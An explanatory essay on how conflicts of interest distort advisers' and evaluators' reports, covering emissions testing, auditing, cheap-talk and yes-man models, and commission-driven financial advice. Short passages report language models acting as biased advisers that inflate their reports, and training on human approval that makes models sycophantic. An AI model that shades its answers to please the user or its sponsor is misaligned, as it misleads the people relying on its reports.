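# Incentives that distort the reports of paid advisers and evaluators

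## Who pays for a report, who relies on it, and why that matters

Advisers and evaluators investigate matters that other people cannot easily investigate themselves. An evaluator, such as an auditor, a credit rating agency or a home inspector, examines something and reports on its condition. An adviser recommends what someone else should do or believe. Both are often paid by a person or company with a stake in the answer. That stake can distort the report through anything from fraud to sincere error, and economists, psychologists and regulators have studied how this happens for decades.

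### Three parties and a car

In New York State, a driver takes their car to a licensed private garage for an emissions test. A mechanic connects to the car's onboard computer and records a pass or a fail. The driver, as owner of the car, is the evaluated party, and the garage is the evaluator. The users of the report are the state, which wants dirty cars repaired or off the road, and everyone who breathes the air. The driver, not the users, chooses and pays the garage.

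*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages have little reason to cheat for the fee alone. They have more to gain from keeping a customer's repair business. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, typically at a gross margin of about half, and owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to bring them back to the same garage the following year. A mechanic who wants to keep the customer can cheat by erasing the stored fault codes or plugging the tester into a clean car of the same make and model.

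Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. One extra competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with about one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect is small and the data are observational, but the pattern did not appear at garages that tested only their own company's or agency's fleet and so had no customers to lose. This makes it hard to attribute the pattern to something about busy neighbourhoods. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports another sign of manipulation. The distribution of emissions readings drops abruptly at the legal limit, and when a state tightened its standard, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

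Undercover operations have seldom caught vehicle inspectors taking bribes, because a garage can pass a car in return for years of repair work without either side mentioning the exchange. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gave economists the standard way to analyse such arrangements. A principal (here the state) relies on a supervisor (the garage) to watch an agent (the driver), and the supervisor and the agent may form a coalition against the principal. Adding a supervisor therefore helps less than it seems to if the agent has more to offer the supervisor than the principal does.

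### What the client wants from the report

In the emissions case, unlike many others, the client has no use for an accurate result. A driver who wants to know whether the engine is sound can ask for that separately. But a company director who hires a consultant to judge a merger she already favours wants a correct answer, because she will lose money if the merger is bad. She may also prefer consultants who agree with her and hire them again. She is both the client and the user of the report, so rewarding agreement makes the advice she receives less reliable, a problem she could in principle fix herself.

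A client who wants a report to persuade other people has no such reason to fix anything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a firm selling new shares, whose officers show investors an audited financial statement and an earnings forecast reviewed by a prestigious investment bank. The firm pays for these, and the investors rely on them. The firm wants the documents to be credible, because they won't persuade investors who don't believe them. This is the best argument for letting the evaluated party pay, but it holds only if investors can tell a strict auditor from a lax one. If they can't, the firm gets the same credit from either and may as well hire the lax one.

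The U.S. Supreme Court drew a related distinction in a 1984 case about the accounting firm Arthur Young. It described a lawyer as the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case in the most favourable light. An auditor who certifies a company's public accounts, by contrast, owes allegiance to its creditors, its stockholders and the investing public, a responsibility "transcending any employment relationship with the client". But this duty doesn't change who pays the auditor. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* objects that the corporations are still the auditors' clients, and that the auditors still have every motive to keep them happy.

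Ties other than payment can also distort a report. A home buyer usually pays the inspector and wants to hear about a leaking roof, but the inspector's next job may come from the estate agent, who wants the sale to close. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported a survey by the National Association of Realtors in which one sales contract in 20 collapsed, nearly a third of them because of the inspection. An agent therefore has some reason to prefer a lenient inspector, and Consumer Reports' *How to Choose a Home Inspector* warns buyers against taking the agent's referral. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 87YY 1/2* prohibits a broker from recommending a particular inspector unless the broker acts exclusively for the buyer.

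But a poor inspection does not prove that anyone pressured the inspector, because haste or incompetence can produce a similar report. Consumer Reports also describes an undercover test by Consumers' Checkbook, a non-profit that rates local services. It hired 12 licensed and certified inspectors to examine a house with 28 known problems, and none found all 28.

### Conflict of interest and independence

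In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies defined a conflict of interest in medicine as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. This definition keeps the core meaning the term already had in many institutional policies. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as the patient's welfare or the accuracy of the accounts. Secondary interests include money, and the passage quoted in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* also lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students or colleagues.

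Whether someone has a conflict of interest depends on their circumstances, not on whether they have done anything wrong. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* states that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. An auditor who depends on one client for half her income has a conflict even when she signs an honest report. People who hear "you have a conflict" as "you are corrupt" tend to defend their honesty when the issue is their circumstances.

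An evaluator is independent if no such tie rewards them for one finding over another, and if a reasonable outsider would agree that none does. The definition includes the outsider because users cannot know what an evaluator is thinking and can only judge the arrangement. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires them to identify threats to their principles, including objectivity, and to apply a "reasonable and informed third party test" when they do. IESBA (2026), the international board whose code has the same framework, sorts the threats into categories that include self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work) and advocacy (promoting the client's cause).

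### Opinions and checkable evidence

How much a conflict of interest can distort a report depends a good deal on whether anyone can check the report. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of communication on this basis. In one group of models, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, the speaker has verifiable evidence and can withhold it but cannot lie. In the other group, which economists call cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty.

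If buyers know that sellers hold evidence about quality and can trust that evidence when they see it, sellers will reveal nearly all of it even when no law requires them to. Suppose that every used car has a certified score between 0 and 100, evenly spread, and that sellers choose whether to show it. If buyers assume that a car without a visible score is average, worth 50, every seller with a score above 50 will show the certificate. The remaining cars then average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 will show theirs too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car shows no certificate. The reasoning fails, however, if a seller can secretly commission several inspections and show only one.

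Much of what advisers sell is opinion, such as that a fund suits the client, a merger is sound, or a risk is acceptable. The client can't verify these claims when deciding, and often can't afterwards either, because a sound recommendation can turn out badly. Economists model unverifiable claims like these as cheap talk.

### The baseline model of biased advice

The founding model is from Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser knows the true value of some quantity and sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The listener knows how much the adviser's interests differ from hers. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour) the adviser divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. The closer the two sides'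 interests, the more informative the best such advice can be. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that these equilibria exist and showed that the theorem still holds.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the standard example with financial advisers in mind. The truth, x, might be the share of her savings that an investor should put into a fund, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She chooses a share a, and her loss is the squared error, (a − x)². The adviser earns something when she invests more, so his loss is (a − x − b)², where b is his bias. If b is 0.1, he would like her to choose a share 0.1 above x, whatever x is.

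If the person relying on the report believed every number the adviser gave, he would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2. He would exaggerate more each time she corrected for it, so she could not reliably work out the exact truth from his reports.

A coarse code can survive. Suppose that he says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some point t. On hearing "low" she does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. For the code to hold, an adviser who sees a truth of exactly t must be indifferent between the two words, which means that his preferred decision, t + 0.1, lies halfway between her two responses:

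t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.3.

So "low" means below 0.3 and leads her to choose 0.15, while "high" means above 0.3 and leads her to choose 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.2 would like her to choose 0.3. He truthfully reports "low", because 0.15 is much closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Having only two possible reports keeps him honest, because the only lie available would push her choice too far above the one he wants.

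He cannot use a third word. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1. In general, n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, so two messages require a bias below 0.25. At 0.25 or above, she learns nothing from the adviser and does just as well by ignoring him and choosing 0.5.

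The table gives the most informative outcome for several sizes of bias. The losses follow from Ottaviani's formulas, and the last column shows what happens if the listener lets the adviser decide.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Distinct messages possible | Listener's average loss after advice | Her loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
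| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

### Why knowing about the bias is not enough

The listener in this example chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, so her average choice is 0.5, the same as the average truth. She isn't misled on average, but she loses detail. The adviser says "high" whether the truth is 0.35 or 0.95, so she makes the same decision in both cases. She can't recover the difference by discounting the word, because the report doesn't contain it.

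This also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is about 0.041. If he could commit to reporting the truth, his loss would fall to 0.01 and hers to zero. He cannot commit, because once he sees the truth he has a reason to shade it, and she knows this.

Ottaviani concludes from the last column of the table that, whenever advice conveys anything in this example, the listener would do better to hand over the decision and accept the bias. The adviser then uses everything he knows and errs by 0.1 each time, for a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.031 when she decides using his advice. She can do slightly better by capping his choice at 0.9. The result depends on her knowing that the bias is modest. If it is above about 0.29, she should decide alone.

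When some listeners take advice literally and the adviser cannot tell which ones, Ottaviani finds an equilibrium in which the adviser inflates every report by his bias, b, divided by the share of naive listeners. If half are naive and the bias is 0.1, he adds 0.2. The sophisticated listeners subtract the 0.2 and learn the truth, but the naive ones follow the inflated report and lose 0.04 on average, more than the 0.031 that a listener loses under the coarse code. Naive listeners also make the bias profitable, which gives fund companies a reason to offer commissions. A state office that must accept every emissions pass is in the same position as a naive listener, however well its staff understand the garages' incentives.

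In laboratory versions of the game, people pass on less information as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but they often reveal more than the equilibrium allows, according to the summary in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave the adviser's role to eight large language models. The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knows the bias can fully correct for such exaggeration, so the models gained nothing from it. The theory's exact intervals are therefore a poor guide to what a given adviser will say, but the direction of the effect and the reason for it have held up much better.

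The model also takes the bias as given, but in practice the user may know neither its size nor its source. A client may reward an adviser for agreeing with what the client already believes. A seller may pay the adviser a commission on whatever the customer buys. An auditor may fear losing the client, or the consulting work that comes with the audit. The evaluated party may approach several evaluators and use only the most favourable report, as a company can when it pays for its own bond rating. An evaluator who means to be honest may still come to see the evidence as the paying side sees it. A sponsor may also decide what the evaluator may test and which results to publish, as AI developers can with the outside testers they pay. This control can mislead users even when every sentence of the report is true.

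## Advice rewarded for agreeing with the client

A director who hires a consultant to judge a merger can pay for agreement without meaning to. She wants him to work hard at estimating what the target company is worth, but she can't see how hard he works, and the true value may take years to emerge. She can only compare his figure with her own rough estimate. If the two are close, she concludes that he was careful and hires him again. A consultant who understands this has a reason to find out what she thinks before he reports.

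### Prendergast's yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a worker who is rewarded for agreeing with his supervisor. The model also fits any adviser whose client can rate him only by her own judgement. The client would rather have the truth than agreement, and the adviser conforms only because she tries to make him work by rewarding reports that match her own judgement.

The client and the adviser each get an imperfect private signal of some true value, and the adviser's signal is more accurate if he puts in more effort. The client cannot observe his effort or the true value, so she pays him more the closer his report is to her own signal. This works well as long as he knows nothing about her signal. Both signals scatter around the same true value, so his best guess at hers is his own, and he reports it. He also has a reason to work, because a more accurate signal will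 be closer to hers on average.

Rewarding an adviser for agreeing with his client distorts his report when he has some clue to what she believes. His best guess at her signal then combines his own evidence with the clue, and he reports that guess, although she needs to know what his evidence alone shows. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, describe the adviser as honestly reporting his best estimate of the client's signal.

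A simplified version shows how far he moves. Call the true value x, the adviser's signal s and the client's signal m. The adviser also gets a glimpse, g, of m. The signals s and m each equal x plus an error, and g equals m plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody knows anything else about x. If the adviser's pay falls with the squared gap between his report and m, he does best to report

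s + w(g − s), where w = (var s + var m) / (var s + var m + var g).

Each variance is the variance of the error in the named signal. The formula is the usual rule for averaging two measurements, with more weight on the more precise one. As an estimate of m, his own signal contains two errors, his and hers, while the glimpse contains only one.

With equal variances, w is 2/3. Suppose the consultant's own analysis leads him to value the target at $60 million, but he infers from a remark over lunch that the director has $90 million in mind. He reports $80 million, two-thirds of the way from his estimate to the one he thinks she holds.

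### Why the client needs the adviser's own signal

The director already has her own estimate, m, and needs the consultant's estimate, s. Suppose that every error variance is 1. If the consultant reported s itself, she could average it with m and cut the error variance of her estimate from 1 to 0.5. Instead, his report repeats much of her own opinion, with added error from his misreading of it.

Even if she knows exactly what he is doing, she can't fully undo it. If she subtracts two-thirds of m from his report and multiplies the result by three, she gets s plus twice the error in his glimpse of m. This has an error variance of 5, compared with 1 for s alone. Combining it with m reduces her error variance only to 0.83.

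A director who takes the report at face value is worse off, because she also becomes too confident. The average squared gap between his figure and hers would be 2 if he reported honestly, but his shading cuts it to 0.67. The two figures therefore seem to confirm each other, and when she averages them she believes her error variance is 0.5 when it is 0.83.

The table varies the accuracy of the glimpse and keeps the other two variances at 1. The last column gives (1 − w)², which is the adviser's gain from making his own signal slightly more accurate, as a share of what he would gain with no glimpse.

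| Error variance of the glimpse | Weight on the glimpse (w) | Client's error variance after the report | Adviser's gain from extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glimpse | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0 (he sees m exactly) | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If an adviser who is paid for agreeing with his client simply repeats her opinion, she knows no more than before she hired him. He also no longer has any reason to work, although the pay was meant to give him one.

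A client who pays advisers for agreeing with her should therefore keep her opinion to herself until the report is in. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* makes this point, then objects that real bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make their views plain. They also let subordinates compare notes, which the model advises against if the boss checks one subordinate's estimate against another's. The post suggests that such bosses may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own who would take a manager's disagreement with his staff as a sign that he is a fool. Both explanations seem plausible, but neither is in Prendergast's model. The model explains how conformity can arise even when a client wants the truth, but it doesn't show that most clients want it.

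### Weak incentives and their cost

Prendergast concludes that an employer may do best to offer no incentive pay, to keep the worker honest. An adviser on a flat fee gains nothing by moving towards the client's view or by working hard, so the client gets more honest advice but less effort.

In the worked example, where all variances are 1, the yes man's report is as useful to the director as an honest report with an error variance of 5. She is therefore better off with an honest consultant on a flat fee, even a much more careless one, as long as his error variance is less than five times the yes man's. If the honest consultant would do no work without a bonus, she should keep the yes man, whose report still contains some information.

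An adviser who dislikes misreporting for its own sake takes a middle course. Suppose his dislike grows with the squared distance between his report and s, at the same rate as his pay falls with the squared distance from m. He then moves only a third of the way towards the glimpse and reports $70 million. If the director knows this, she reduces her error variance to 0.56. A weaker bonus keeps his report closer to s.

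Prendergast also expects decision-making to become more centralised when advisers want to conform. This is plausible because a client who keeps hearing her own opinion has little reason to let the adviser decide. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the listener often does best by letting the biased adviser decide.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that effort and honesty need not conflict, because a better contract gets both. As Ottaviani and Sørensen summarise it, the client also asks the adviser for his private information. In the merger example, the director could ask for the consultant's guess at her view, which sets his pay, and for his own finding, which doesn't affect it. He then has no reason to distort the finding. She can restore his reason to work by raising the rate of pay for the guess, unless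 he can see her view perfectly.

This is a good answer to Prendergast's model, but it works only if the consultant believes that the second number has no consequences. If he thinks an unwelcome finding will lose him the next contract, he will also adjust that number to suit the client, and that incentive is harder to change than a formal pay scheme.

Nyman and Cummins (2005), in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, study employees competing for promotion and reach a different recommendation about incentives. The employees become yes men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. The firm may respond by making the prize for promotion larger, whereas Prendergast would consider removing the incentive. It could also give employees similar tasks or have a committee evaluate them, so that one supervisor's opinion matters less. Whether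 stronger incentives help or hurt therefore depends on what the reward compares. The finding about strong opinions and scarce information seems less sensitive to the details, and it describes the merger case well.

### Advisers who want to look well informed

An adviser who doesn't know what his client thinks may still hold back his evidence, because he wants a reputation for knowing his subject. Ottaviani and Sørensen model an adviser who cares only about that reputation. He gets a signal and makes a report. The client then learns the truth, compares it with the report, and revises her opinion of his ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, in general, such an adviser won't say what he believes.

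Suppose that everyone's starting estimate of some quantity is 50. The adviser's signal is 80 and deserves as much weight as the starting estimate, so his honest best estimate is 65. He knows that his signal is probably too high and that a very well-informed adviser would most likely have seen something near 65, so he wants the client to think that his own signal was 65. An adviser with that signal would honestly estimate 57.5, so he reports 57.5 if the client takes reports to be honest. Unlike the yes man, who guesses at the client's private opinion, he has moved his report towards what everyone already believed.

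The client can work this out too, so the fine detail in the reports stops being credible. In the main version of the model, at most two messages remain credible, which amount to "higher than expected" and "lower than expected", so the adviser can convey the direction of his evidence but not its strength. If the starting belief is concentrated enough, he conveys nothing. These coarse messages resemble those in Crawford and Sobel's model, but here the adviser doesn't care what the client decides.

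The limit of two messages depends on one convenient set of assumptions, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a case with three. Full honesty is possible in special cases. One is a symmetrical problem in which nobody has any prior idea of the answer, so the adviser has no conventional view to move towards. Another is an adviser who either knows the exact truth or has pure noise and can't tell which, because any number other than his signal is almost certain to be wrong. Most professional advice is somewhere between these cases, and the adviser still has an incentive to move his report towards the expected answer.

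### Advisers who do not want to look biased

Advisers can worry about their reputation for motives as well as for ability. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the client wants. The client, however, thinks he may be biased and always prefer one particular decision.

One of Morris's illustrations is an investor whose financial adviser may be trying to offload surplus stock. Let an honest adviser be right three times in four about whether the asset is good, and let a biased one always say "buy". The investor begins by thinking that the two types are equally likely. An honest adviser now says "buy", and the asset does well. A biased adviser was certain to say "buy" and an honest one had only a 75% chance of doing so. The probability that he is honest therefore falls from 50% to

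0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 43%.

If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does badly, the client's estimate of the chance that he is honest falls to 20%. If he says "don't buy", it rises to 100% however the asset performs, because only an honest adviser ever says that. Saying "buy" lowers the estimate even if the asset does well, though by less.

In Morris's model, an honest adviser who believes the asset is good therefore has a reason to advise against it. He cares about the client's future decisions, so he wants his future advice to carry weight. He can have this reason without being vain or worried about his income. If the future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information. Even the biased adviser stops trying to influence the client, since the client would not believe him.

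The client's suspicion can also restrain a biased adviser, and it helps her learn whether an adviser is biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. Whether they do also depends on his assumption that the client knows which way a biased adviser would lean. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which concern for reputation makes unbiased experts deliberately take a politically incorrect stance.

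When the evaluated party pays the evaluator, a favourable report looks suspicious. Morris's argument implies that an honest evaluator who cares about outside readers may therefore be too harsh, while the wish to please the client makes him too lenient. The two pressures won't cancel exactly, because that would require the report's users to be watching and to matter to him as much as the client does.

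### Experiments on conforming to the boss

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested whether people shift their opinions to please someone who controls their pay. They asked 500 students in Lyon for their opinions, on a scale from 1 to 100, about a naïve painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and giving legal status to illegal immigrants. They then made 125 students managers and the other 375 workers.

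In each round, three workers learned their manager's opinion on one of the topics and answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager could look at their scores and opinions before giving one worker 10 points and the other two 5 points each, a difference worth about 28 euro cents. In the main treatment, workers could revise their opinions before the manager saw them. In a comparison treatment, they could also revise their opinions, but a random draw decided who got the larger payment.

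When a worker and manager started with different opinions, the worker moved closer to the manager's opinion in 57% of cases when the manager set the pay and in 32% when it was set at random. The worker matched the manager's opinion exactly in 11% and 5% of cases, respectively. Some people evidently like to agree with a person of higher status even when it earns them nothing, but much of the movement was strategic. Workers who had said an opinion was important to them moved less.

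The workers were right to expect managers to reward agreement. When opinions were fixed, having the best quiz score in the group raised a worker's chance of the larger payment by about 32 percentage points, and having the opinion closest to the manager's raised it by about 22. When workers could revise their opinions, and managers knew it, managers discounted the flattery, but having the closest opinion still raised the chance by about 10 points. Of the 71 managers whose behaviour Robin and colleagues could classify, 20 rewarded only performance, 22 rewarded both performance and agreement, and 10 rewarded only agreement. Most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

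Robin and colleagues also tried three changes to the rules. Charging workers one point, about 6 cents, to revise an opinion raised the share who left it alone from 37% to 64%. Giving all three workers the same, longer quiz made their scores easier to compare, and managers put somewhat more weight on performance. Tying the manager's pay to the group's total score increased that weight further. But under both of these last two changes, having the opinion closest to the manager's still raised a worker's chance of being chosen by about 16 or 17 percentage points, and workers conformed as much as before. Favouritism still didn't directly reduce the manager's pay, because her pay didn't depend on which worker she chose.

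The experiment used students and tiny stakes, and it doesn't test Prendergast's mechanism. The managers rewarded agreement about reggae even though they could see the quiz scores and an opinion about reggae is no evidence of quiz performance. If real clients do the same, the problem is wider than Prendergast's model suggests, and a better measure of the adviser's work will reduce it but not remove it.

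A field experiment comes closer to testing the model's implication about hiding the client's view. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, studied Chinese local civil servants who each worked under two leaders, only one of whom would evaluate them. The experiment covered 3,700 civil servants, according to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*. At the start of the year, the researchers told some of them which leader would evaluate them and left the others uncertain. Those who knew put effort into pleasing that leader, partly by favouring tasks the leader cared about and could see. Uncertainty discouraged this and improved the civil servants' work. The experiment concerned effort rather than advice, but it suggests that people cater less to an evaluator's tastes when they don't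 know who the evaluator will be.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the courtiers of China's late Qin dynasty to AI models trained on human approval, which can learn to seem helpful rather than to be correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If the people who compare answers favour those that accept their premises, training can turn that preference into a rule that agreement is good, and then amplify it.

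### When later outcomes solve the problem

Prendergast's client compares the report with her own opinion because she has nothing better. If the true value comes out in time, she can pay the adviser for closeness to x instead of m. In the merger example, he would then report his best estimate of x. He would still give some weight to his glimpse of the director's opinion, because it is evidence too, so even a sincere adviser can return part of her opinion to her as if it were fresh evidence. But that weight falls from two-thirds to one-third. He reports $70 million rather than $80 million, and her error variance, after she has allowed for his weighting, is 0.56 rather than 0.83. To get it down to 0.5, she still has to hide her opinion or ask for his own finding separately.

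An adviser whose reward is his reputation may shade his report even though the client always learns the truth, as happens in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model and in Morris's. Morris notes that a client who could commit to rewarding accuracy would generally do so, and that his result also depends on the adviser being unable to prove what he saw. If the adviser could produce the evidence afterwards, concern for his reputation could keep him honest.

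Acting on advice can also change the outcome that would have tested it. Levitt and Snyder's *Is no news bad news?* (1997) studies someone who runs a project and has private early signs of whether it will succeed. His employer can get this information at no extra cost only if it doesn't lead her to intervene in a way that affects the result. If she does intervene, the result is weaker evidence of the work he did at the start, so he has less reason to do that work. The merger consultant is hard to judge for a similar reason. If he warns against the deal and the director calls it off, nobody finds out whether he was right. If he endorses it and it fails, he can blame her management of the new company. A forecast of next quarter's sales is much easier to score, provided that nobody changes the sales plan because of it.

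## Commissions paid by sellers, and what disclosing them does

Whereas a yes man shades his advice because his client rewards agreement, an adviser on commission is paid by the company whose product he recommends, and only if the customer buys. Many customers don't realise this. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) cites a survey of 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe, more than half of whom thought that advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who had bought through an adviser or broker reported paying a direct fee.

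### How far a commission moves the recommendation

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011), the same two economists model an adviser who gains from commissions but loses something when a customer buys the wrong product. Two firms sell rival products, A and B, and one of them suits the customer better. Only the adviser has useful information about which, and from it he works out a probability, q, that A is right for her. He earns f_A if she buys A and f_B if she buys B, and an unsuitable purchase costs him w. He does best to recommend A whenever q is at least

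q* = ½ − (f_A − f_B) / 2w.

Suppose that an unsuitable sale costs him $400, and that A pays him a $300 commission while B pays $100. Then q* is 0.25, so he will recommend A even when there is a 70% chance that B would suit her better. The table shows results for different gaps between the two commissions, with his cost held at $400 and every value of q assumed to be equally likely.

| Extra commission on A | Lowest q at which he recommends A | Customers he sends to A | Customers who get the right product |
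|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| $80 | 0.40 | 60% | 74% |
| $200 | 0.25 | 75% | 69% |
| $320 | 0.10 | 90% | 59% |
| $400 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

A small gap between the two commissions does little harm, because it changes the adviser's recommendation only when the two products were about equally likely to suit the client. The harm grows faster than the gap, and when the gap reaches $400 the advice is worth nothing.

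The adviser's cost, w, may be a fine, the risk of losing his licence and future commissions, or his own concern for the customer. Doctors usually care what happens to their patients, but this does not always keep fees from influencing their referrals. In 1948 the American Medical Association reported complaints that some physicians had chosen for their patients "the surgeon willing to make the greatest division of fees".

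### Sellers who bid for the recommendation

Only the difference between the commissions appears in the formula, so two large commissions can cancel out. If the firms have the same costs, they offer the same commission, and the adviser recommends whichever product he thinks is more suitable. An adviser who cares less about suitability is easier to sway, so both firms offer him more. Suppose again that every q is equally likely, and that each product's price is $1,000 above its cost. Each firm then offers $600 if an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $400, and $900 if it costs him $100. His advice is unbiased in both cases. A high commission is therefore weak evidence of bad advice unless the rival firm pays less.

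When one firm has lower costs, it offers advisers a larger commission and wins more recommendations. Inderst and Ottaviani consider part of this bias useful, because it moves customers who would be almost equally happy with either product to the one that costs less to supply. Disclosure reduces the bias. A customer who sees a large commission trusts the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so both firms cut their commissions, and the low-cost firm cuts more. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that disclosure makes the market less efficient when advisers care a great deal about suitability and more efficient when they care little. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* illustrates the second case with a broker whose future reputation does not matter.

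This argument against disclosure is weaker than it first appears, because firms in the model charge customers the full expected value of whatever they buy. Any gain in efficiency therefore goes to the firms and the adviser, so a regulator whose job is to protect customers has little reason to count it.

### Salespeople who must also find customers

Many advisers work for the seller and have to find customers before they can advise them. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) shows why a firm that would lose money from unsuitable sales may still tolerate them. The firm pays its agent a salary, adds a commission for a sale, and withholds both if the product turns out not to suit the customer.

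Suppose that the firm wants him to sell only when the product has at least a 60% chance of suiting the customer, and that half of all unsuitable sales come to light. A sale at exactly 60% then carries a 20% risk of losing everything. He is indifferent between selling and not selling if

0.8 × (salary + commission) = salary,

so the commission has to be a quarter of the salary. If only one unsuitable sale in ten comes to light, the risk is 4% and the commission has to be about 4% of the salary. Anything higher tempts him to sell to people the product won't suit.

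A commission that small gives him little reason to look for customers. The firm can solve this by raising his salary and commission together, but that is expensive, so it settles for a lower standard and accepts some sales on which it expects to lose money. The standard is lower still when customers are hard to find. More rival firms make customers harder to find, so competition can increase misselling.

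Liability has the opposite effect, since a heavier penalty for unsuitable sales leads the firm to choose a higher standard. Financial institutions reportedly paid £12 billion in compensation after a review of British private pension sales in 1994.

### Customers who see through the commission

Inderst and Ottaviani's *How (not) to pay for advice* compares "wary" customers, who understand the adviser's incentives, with naive ones, who think his advice is unbiased. In the paper's model, one firm sells a premium product, and the customer can also buy a basic one at cost.

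A wary customer who cannot see the commission looks at the price, and if it leaves the firm a large margin, she expects the firm to pay for recommendations. The firm therefore does best by selling the premium product at cost, which shows her that it has no reason to pay commissions. The adviser instead charges her a fee for unbiased advice and passes the profit back to the firm.

A naive customer trusts the adviser whatever the price. Suppose the premium product carries a margin of $500 and she thinks there is a 30% chance he will recommend it. She expects to pay an average margin of $150. If the commission leads him to recommend it to 60% of such customers, the average is $300. The firm can profit from her mistake only through the price of the product, so it raises the price and the commission, and the adviser drops his fee, which makes the advice appear free. The firm has little reason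 to correct her, because even a monopolist earns more from customers who make this mistake.

Banning or capping commissions protects naive customers but can hurt wary ones. If a specialised product suits one customer in ten, an adviser on a flat fee can recommend the basic product to everybody and be right nine times in ten without asking any questions. A commission on the specialised product gives him a reason to find out which customers it suits. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore prefer disclosure, provided it makes naive customers wary. In their misselling model, disclosure also lets a firm that pays its agents modest commissions charge more, because customers have better grounds for trusting the advice.

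### Insurance agents in India

Researchers usually struggle to show that advice was bad, because the right product depends on the customer. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) addresses this by studying life insurance in India, where the right product is unusually clear. A term policy pays out only if the holder dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings, but do it badly.

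One endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees (about $500) a year for 16 years. A term policy with the same initial cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. Someone who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8% would have left his family more than the endowment policy would have, whichever year he died. If he was still alive after 25 years, he would have had 50% more.

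But the agent had a financial interest in selling the endowment policy. At one Indian bank, first-year commission was capped at 35% of the premium for whole life policies and 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy and about 690 from the term policy.

Anagol and colleagues sent trained shoppers to insurance agents. The shoppers had memorised scripts and did not know the hypotheses. In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the shoppers say they wanted cover against risk and would rather save in a bank, but only 9% of agents in the next pilot visits recommended term insurance.

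The main experiment randomly varied what shoppers needed and, separately, what they believed. Some shoppers said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which called for term insurance. Others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, which gave them some reason to buy a whole life policy. Each shopper also mentioned having heard that one of the two products might be good.

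Among agents whose shopper needed term insurance, 5% recommended only term and 74% recommended only whole life. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the shopper needed it, and 10 points more likely if the shopper had heard it was good, whether or not that belief matched the shopper's need.

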